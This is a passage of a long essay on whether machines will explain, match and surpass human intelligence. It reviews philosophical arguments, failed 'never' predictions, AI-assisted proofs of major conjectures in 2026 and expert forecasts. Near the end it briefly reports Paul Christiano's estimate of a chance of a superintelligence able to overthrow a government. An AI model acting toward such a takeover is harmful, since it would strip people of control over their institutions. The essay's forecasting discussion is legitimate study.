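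Commenters added more examples. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that a crystal one atom thick would be unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, which is such a crystal. One commenter explained that the theory was correct for crystals of infinite size. Another replied that physicists should still have thought of supporting the sheet on a backing. Earlier astronomers had argued that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars would appear to shift during the year. Their reasoning was sound, but the stars were so far away that nobody could detect the shift until the 1830s.

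In these cases the pessimists started from a well-supported theory and made one false assumption, for instance about how far away the stars were. Comte's forecast was not as well grounded. Fraunhofer had already published his observations of dark lines, and in 1835, the year of the forecast, Charles Wheatstone reported that the sparks of different metals have different bright lines. Nobody had yet connected the dark lines with the bright ones, so a well-informed reader at the time could have doubted that anyone would soon analyse a star, but had no grounds for claiming that it could "never" be done "by any means".

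Du Bois-Reymond's *ignorabimus* depends on the assumption that explaining means describing the motion of atoms, and McGinn assumes that people have only two ways to reach the concept they need to explain consciousness. Both assumptions have much less support than Kelvin's physics had in 1890, and Kelvin was still wrong. Du Bois-Reymond and McGinn could be right that people will never explain consciousness, but their arguments don't justify much confidence in that conclusion.

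### Explanations that nobody can grasp

In McGinn's sense, a problem is closed to a particular kind of mind, so a machine that formed concepts differently from people might find the explanation of consciousness even if no person could. If du Bois-Reymond was right, no machine could find it, because his limit applies even to Laplace's mind. Turing's limit also applies to machines.

Institutions extend human understanding less than machines might. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but a company can build one because each part is understood by someone. If a concept is beyond every human being, a thousand people in a research institute will not understand it either. They could still store and use a theory that none of them found intuitive, which Vlerick and Boudry think is possible.

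If a machine produced a correct theory of how the brain thinks and nobody could understand it, people could still check its predictions against experiments. Doctors could use it to choose drugs, and engineers might use it to build better machines. The limits of human understanding would hardly matter for these purposes.

If people couldn't follow a theory of the brain, that would matter to anyone who wanted to understand the brain. It would also matter for safety, because people would have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try. The theory could predict behaviour correctly in a million experiments and fail in the next, and someone who understood it would have a better chance of seeing where.

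## From an explained mind to a built one

Scientists could explain natural intelligence without anyone being able to build an intelligent machine, and engineers could build one before anyone has explained the brain. The history of technology has examples of both. The table gives dates because an example's place in it can change as people learn more.

| | People could make it | People could not make it |
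| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained | Nuclear reactors in 1942. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained fission in 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team used it in the first reactor. | Fusion power stations in 2026. Physicists have known since 1939 how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but no power station makes electricity this way. |
| | | A living cell in 2026. Biologists know what most of its main parts do, but nobody has made one from simple chemicals. |
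| Not explained | Steam engines in 1712. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. | Nuclear power in 1890. Nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. |
| | Aspirin in 1899. Bayer sold it for seven decades before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. | |

Fusion shows how much engineering can remain after something has been explained. The Sun can rely on a very slow reaction because it is so big. A cubic metre of its core gives off less than 300 watts. A power station has to run a much faster reaction, in gas several times hotter than the Sun's core, and hold the gas in place without the Sun's gravity. In December 2022 researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the lasers had used about 300 megajoules of electricity.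 The difficulty with cells is assembly. In 2010 Craig Venter's team gave a bacterium a genome they had made in the laboratory, but they needed an existing cell to put it in.

Newcomen's engine and aspirin worked before anyone knew why, and the same is true of trained neural networks today. So the second conclusion, that machines will reach and pass the human level, needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from an explanation of the brain or require one.

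### The existence proof

The argument that does most of the work is short:

1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. Human brains work entirely by physical means.
3. So a physical system can be intelligent.

Mathematicians call this kind of argument an existence proof, because it shows that something is possible by giving an example. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also argue that brains, like computers, are made of mundane parts. This is their reply to people who see nothing profound in a single transistor and conclude that intelligence must need some deeper ingredient.

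The history of science supports the premise that brains work by physical means. In 1700 a well-informed person could reasonably have doubted this, but physiological evidence for causal closure has since made it much harder to doubt. The explanations of lightning and planetary motion add very little support. Supporting this premise is a smaller role than the track-record argument gives to history, but the evidence for the premise is strong.

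The existence proof shows only that intelligence is physically possible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The Sun shows that fusion is possible, but engineers still have no fusion power station.

Brains are a more encouraging example than the Sun, though. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs at body temperature on roughly 20 watts. It doesn't depend on extreme heat or pressure, so if engineers fail to match it, that will probably be because they can't find or reproduce the right organisation.

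### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two arguments that go from possibility to a forecast. "AI" in these arguments means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
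4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Here, a machine is a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could destroy the necessary technology, for example, or governments could ban the research. He doesn't count everything that might go wrong as a defeater, because his conclusion that there will be AI unless there are defeaters would then be almost trivial.

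The premise about capacity is the most doubtful. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, and he points to the steady progress of biology. But a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and neuroscientists have struggled to model even the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*.

The evolutionary argument avoids this difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
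2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without understanding or foresight. People have some of both, so they should be able to produce it faster. They wouldn't need to copy a brain, since they could use a process of learning or selection to find the organisation that intelligence requires.

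This argument has a selection effect of its own. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had, so human existence can't show that it was easy. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because people would be here to ask the question even if those animals weren't clever. Their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and each independently became good at solving problems. This suggests that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce clever animals, although it is weaker evidence about the final step to human intelligence.

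In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He also pointed out that early enthusiasts had been badly wrong. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021.

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that machines can't have what brains have. Most of them accept that brains are physical, so they have to say which further step fails.

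### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets minds apart from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his premise that a machine must be a "concrete instantiation of a formal system". His argument has four steps:

1. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is free of contradictions, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, G.
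3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine, whichever machine it is.

The argument depends on the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel showed that *if* the system is free of contradictions, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system has no contradictions. But this system is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning, and people are often wrong about whether a system has contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

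Turing had given much the same answer in 1948. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes his reply that the argument "rests essentially on the condition that the machine must not make errors". Intelligence doesn't require this, and a machine that sometimes makes mistakes can assert G, just as a person can.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) restates a version of it as an experiment. An experimenter hands a mathematician the specification of a computer program and asks what she would assert if that program described her. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that the program, together with the assumption that it describes her, never leads to a falsehood. She then infers that the Gödel statement for this combination is true. But the combination can't produce that statement, and she just has, so the program doesn't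 describe her.

This version depends on her complete trust in her own reasoning. In a 1995 reply to Penrose, Chalmers argued that such trust leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The sensible response is to give up that complete trust, in which case she could still be a machine.

Even if Penrose were right that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer program can reproduce, engineers might still build an intelligent machine. Penrose accepts that these processes are physical, and Chalmers points out that an artificial system could use them too. Chalmers's own arguments do not require the machine to be a computer.

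### Causal powers

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people who pass questions into the room think somebody inside understands Chinese, but the person is only following instructions. Searle argued that a machine would also need the brain's causal powers to understand, just as digesting a pizza takes more than a computer simulation of a stomach.

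Searle did not object to thinking machines as such. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that Searle called our bodies and brains machines. An artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could therefore think.

This argument depends on the premise that manipulating symbols can't amount to understanding. As with the claim that understanding requires consciousness, the forecast about machines can survive even if this premise is true, because the room gives the right answers. Chalmers therefore stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour.

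The comparison with digestion is also less persuasive than it looks, because simulating a process sometimes carries it out. A computer that simulates long division actually divides, even though a simulated stomach digests nothing. Rapaport argues that cognition is more like division than digestion because it consists in processing information.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith are strict materialists who think that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument of the book's 2022 edition, which runs roughly as follows:

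1. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
2. A machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of the brain, or of the environments that people cope with.
3. Brains and those environments are complex systems, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

In a complex system, in this sense, energy constantly flows through the system, its parts change roles, its boundaries shift, and small differences at the start can become large. The system is also non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases, or over the past, may not show what will happen in one case over time.

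Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters described. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so wealth seems to grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 90% of the original amount (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a typical player has about 0.5% of the starting sum, but the average across all possible players is about 130 times the starting sum because a tiny number of them become enormously rich.

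They argue that the same problem affects machine learning. A network that does well on its training examples is guaranteed to do well later only if later cases come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing new kinds of situation, so the guarantee never applies.

Defenders of the emulation argument often appeal to the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but a much weaker one to building a new intelligent system.

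Jonathan Simon makes this distinction in a review of the book for *dialectica* (2023). Meteorologists can't predict exactly when and where a given hurricane will make landfall, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an engineer might build something with human-level intelligence without copying any particular person. Simon also doubts that useful approximations are always out of reach. Nobody has a general exact solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet in 2022 NASA steered a spacecraft into a small asteroid.

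Rapaport objects to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith often write that no known mathematics can model a complex system, but their conclusion requires that no possible mathematics could. They offer no proof like the one Turing gave for his limit on computer programs. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022), Smith says that success would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. But people before Newton and Leibniz did not foresee calculus either.

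The weakest premise is that a machine would need an adequate model at all. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People respond to hurricanes and stock markets without an adequate model of either, and they often respond badly. Non-ergodicity makes prediction hard for brains as well as machines, so it doesn't show that machines must do worse. Evolution also produced brains without any mathematical model of them.

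### A proof that learning takes too long

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle have human-like cognition. They argue that nobody could create such a computer in practice, because finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time.

Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. From these she must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like, a program that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time. Hers has to do only a little better. In general, the program A must satisfy

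Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in s. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the complexity of the situations, n, increases, but not too fast.

The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide, from a supply of examples with yes-or-no labels, whether some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time as the examples get larger.

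If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could feed it the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. This test would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method exists and that present AI systems are only "decoys" that resemble human minds until somebody tests them rigorously.

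Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the premise that fails. The proof works only if the fast method can learn from any examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including ones designed to hide their pattern, as a cryptographic code does. But Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method could learn from examples like these and still fail on a code.

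Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then imply that no computer could learn to recognise what is in the photographs, which computers learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender could reply that human behaviour includes some of these hard cases, because people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would then be part of the data, which might make the procedure much easier to learn. He argues only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable.

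The theorem also differs from the forecast because Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas a human-level machine has to perform tasks as well as they do. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player without imitating how people play.

### Past the human level

The existence proof gives no example of anything more intelligent than a person, so it can't show that machines will exceed the human level. The history of technology is more helpful, because it shows no general pattern of machines improving until they match a living thing and then stopping. Cranes lift more than any animal, telescopes see further than any eye, and an airliner cruises at more than twice the speed of a diving falcon. Engineers haven't surpassed nature at everything, though, and no robot's hand heals itself as a human hand does.

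Real ceilings usually come from physics. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of a heat engine has an upper limit, which later physicists wrote as

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of the heat into work. This limit has nothing to do with the strength of the horses that steam engines replaced.

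Physics and logic presumably limit intelligence too, but there is little reason to think that people have reached those limits. Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, while electrical signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit so recently.

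Whether engineers can go beyond human-level intelligence depends on the method they use to reach it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy would only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning method or train for longer.

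Speed is another route. If engineers could run an emulated brain at 100 times its normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than four days. This requires affordable, faster hardware and work that doesn't depend on slower processes. A biologist who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for cells to grow. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but a faster machine could still do things that no person could do in a lifetime.

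Copying would help in a similar way. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, whereas engineers can copy a finished program in minutes. But the copies help only if there are enough computers to run them and the work can be split into parts. A thousand competent mathematicians can check a thousand cases at once, but they may not have the one idea needed to solve the problem.

Machines could go furthest beyond the human level by designing better machines. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers argues that this depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

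Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some scale where such percentages make sense. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing, for instance, helped to invent the computer, and an average person would not have. No solved mystery shows which pattern machine improvement would follow.

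The second conclusion requires only that machines do better than the best people, by any margin, which could happen without this kind of runaway growth. The proportionality thesis matters to the separate claim that machines will soon be far ahead of people.

People might also decide to stop developing machine intelligence. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is more likely to block progress than any technical obstacle. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, when he discussed this with them, that the United States government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. That reasoning isn't conclusive, since the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 while the Soviet Union kept its own.

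## The record of what machines were said never to do

People have made claims about what machines will never do since at least 1950, and we can now check many of them. This record is better evidence about whether machines will reach the human level than the history of explaining lightning or heredity, because it is about machines.

### Turing's doubt about induction

Turing (1950) discussed a family of objections under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". They all take the form that machines can do many things, but nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new".

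Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were relying on induction. A person of that time had seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for anything slightly different, so people naturally concluded that machines must be like that. Turing thought the sample was misleading because many of these limitations came from the machines' very small storage capacity, which engineers could increase. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

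He also doubted that "the works and customs of mankind" are good material for induction unless someone examines a very large part of space and time. Otherwise people reason like English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

This doubt also applies to the track-record argument, because the explanation of a natural phenomenon such as lightning is a work of mankind. A list of solved mysteries records what researchers have done over about four centuries, mostly on problems they could test by experiment. Someone who infers from it that researchers will also explain intelligence may be making the children's mistake.

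The pessimists' induction is riskier, though, because "No machine will ever do X" covers every machine anyone could build, so a single counterexample refutes it. A few unsolved mysteries would not refute the track-record argument. Turing also had a better reason for optimism than a list of past successes. He could explain what had kept machines so limited and why that was about to change. Norton thinks every good induction needs local facts of this kind.

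### Notes falling off a wall

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes a cartoon about these predictions. As Muehlhauser describes it in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a man representing the human race frantically writes down tasks that only human intelligence can perform and tapes the notes to a wall, but they fall off almost as fast as he can put them up. Muehlhauser adds that machines could not drive cars when the cartoon appeared but could by the time he wrote. In 2009 a robot called Adam did some science by forming and testing its own hypotheses about yeast. Muehlhauser thinks people who defend human uniqueness by pointing to the remaining notes are fighting "a losing battle", like those who defend the existence of God by pointing to whatever science hasn't explained.

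A cartoonist can choose which notes to draw, so the cartoon has the same selection bias as a list of solved mysteries. It also treats the fallen notes as a single series. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) disputes this in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins have little in common, and in her view grouping them is a marketing pitch. If she is right, a machine's success at chess is very weak evidence about whether another machine will learn to drive.

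Bender's objection works well against Muehlhauser's examples, most of which needed a separate machine. Deep Blue, for instance, could not have written a sentence. The objection works less well against recent systems, because a single language model can now write essays and software, prove theorems and answer questions about photographs. When one system can do many of the things machines were said never to do, it is more reasonable to expect it to do others.

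When a machine does something it was said never to do, people often decide that the task never required intelligence, a response AI researchers call the AI effect. Turing anticipated this, remarking that describing how a machine could do such a task makes little impression, because people assume that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of art. They write that some people who doubted ten years ago that machines could ever make art now say that pretty pictures were always possible for a machine, and ask whether the art has any soul.

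In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on when to start worrying about AI. One sign would be that it had solved some of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

People sometimes have good reason to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence once a machine can do it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. A test is more informative if people agree beforehand on what passing it would show. The tendency to reclassify tasks this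 way, known as the AI effect, changes what people call intelligent but doesn't change what machines can do.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought the falling notes proved very little. His main argument in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The first-step fallacy is the assumption that an early success starts a path that leads all the way to the goal. But someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

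The field's early history supports Bar-Hillel's warning. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until forty years later.

Dreyfus also made mistakes, but by underestimating machines. Papert (1968) mocks him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players. But Dreyfus could still be right that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next.

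In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that one obstacle to machine intelligence was abduction, one of three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction works out what the premises imply, induction generalises from past cases, and abduction guesses at an explanation. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust pipe is using abduction. The rattle could have many causes, and the mechanic has to draw on a wide knowledge of cars to decide which are worth considering.

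Larson argued that AI systems relied on deduction and induction, and that no combination of the two would produce abduction. He claimed that how to program abduction was a mystery with no known route to a solution, so success at narrow tasks brought machines no closer to general intelligence. He didn't claim that machines could never perform abduction.

Bar-Hillel's point also applies to the track-record argument, since success in explaining lightning, disease and heredity might not show that intelligence can be explained too. But the objection gets weaker as a project advances. Human-level intelligence means being able to do a definite range of tasks, and the more of them machines can do, the fewer a hidden obstacle could block. A single obstacle could still keep machines below that level, so the most useful evidence comes from the tasks that sceptics considered hardest.

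### Machine-made proofs

Mathematical research was one of those tasks. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) summarises how quickly machines improved at mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours.

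That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model proved that an initially smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. As Aaronson notes, the proof builds on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In October OpenAI published 372 more results. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), one of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

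On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians widely regarded it as their most important open problem. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at a dinner the evening before the release had asked him whether AI was still several years away from proving it.

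The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could read all of it, so mathematicians had to establish that it was correct in other ways. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library of mathematics.
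2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in the library.
4. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed all his checks.

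Two days before Sernau's version appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another well-known conjecture, which Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent increases faster than any fixed power of the table's width. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had regarded proving this as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

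These results avoid much of the selection effect in Kurzweil's cartoon. In a comment in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky says that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he recalls, without having counted, that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other mathematical problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

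The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But his *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided it for months. This is a good reason not to take the proof as evidence that a machine can replace a mathematician. But his argument doesn't apply to most of OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt.

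The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the result shouldn't be called a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Nobody has much insight into this one yet. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians raised a similar objection in 1976, when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map, so this one may not be just the AI effect. Their view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but the machine still helped to settle a question that people had failed to settle for 167 years.

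The results count against Larson's claim but do not refute it. To find a long proof, a mathematician has to guess which unproved statements would lead to the result if they were true, which is much like guessing at an explanation. Machines now do this well, because engineers trained networks to do it without anyone first working out how to program it. But a computer can check guesses in mathematics, so success there is weaker evidence that machines can find explanations that people have to test by experiment.

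### Easy questions that machines get wrong

Machines still fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different details. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

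The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer a whole family correctly four times over, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five best averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the eighteen models scored 18.6%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got only about 70% of families right (0.978¹⁶). If it had failed exactly the same questions every time, it would have got about 91% right (0.978⁴). Its actual score is close to 91%, so most of its errors come from a few questions it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from such questions and half from inconsistent answers.

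About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. Giving a model more time to reason hardly helped with these. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for whole families rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses.

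Kelly and colleagues' results don't show that people are more reliable than machines. The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed in trials, and only families in which at least three out of four people had answered the first question correctly. Individual people still got only 90.8% of those first questions right, and the researchers didn't ask people to answer sixteen times. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would answer all four questions in a family correctly about 68% of the time. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people.

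So it is misleading to place machines at a single point below or above people. They haven't reached the human level at everything, because they are still unreliable at some of the simplest visual tasks. But these weaknesses can disappear quickly. The website for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, once described it as a test on which ordinary human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models. The website now shows those two words crossed out.

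### What forecasters now argue about

Forecasters disagree about what this evidence implies. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that machines do best. Researchers can test whether a new method trains a better model, so a machine can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that work. He also cites METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

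The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need better models more than new theories. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that present models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive.

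Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% probability that AI could keep improving itself very rapidly over the next three years without more computers or new data from the world. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that the process would continue for long. His median date for full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the probability of such rapid improvement above 50%. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

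Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect machines to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. To measure it, they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology does. For example, an AI-designed drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

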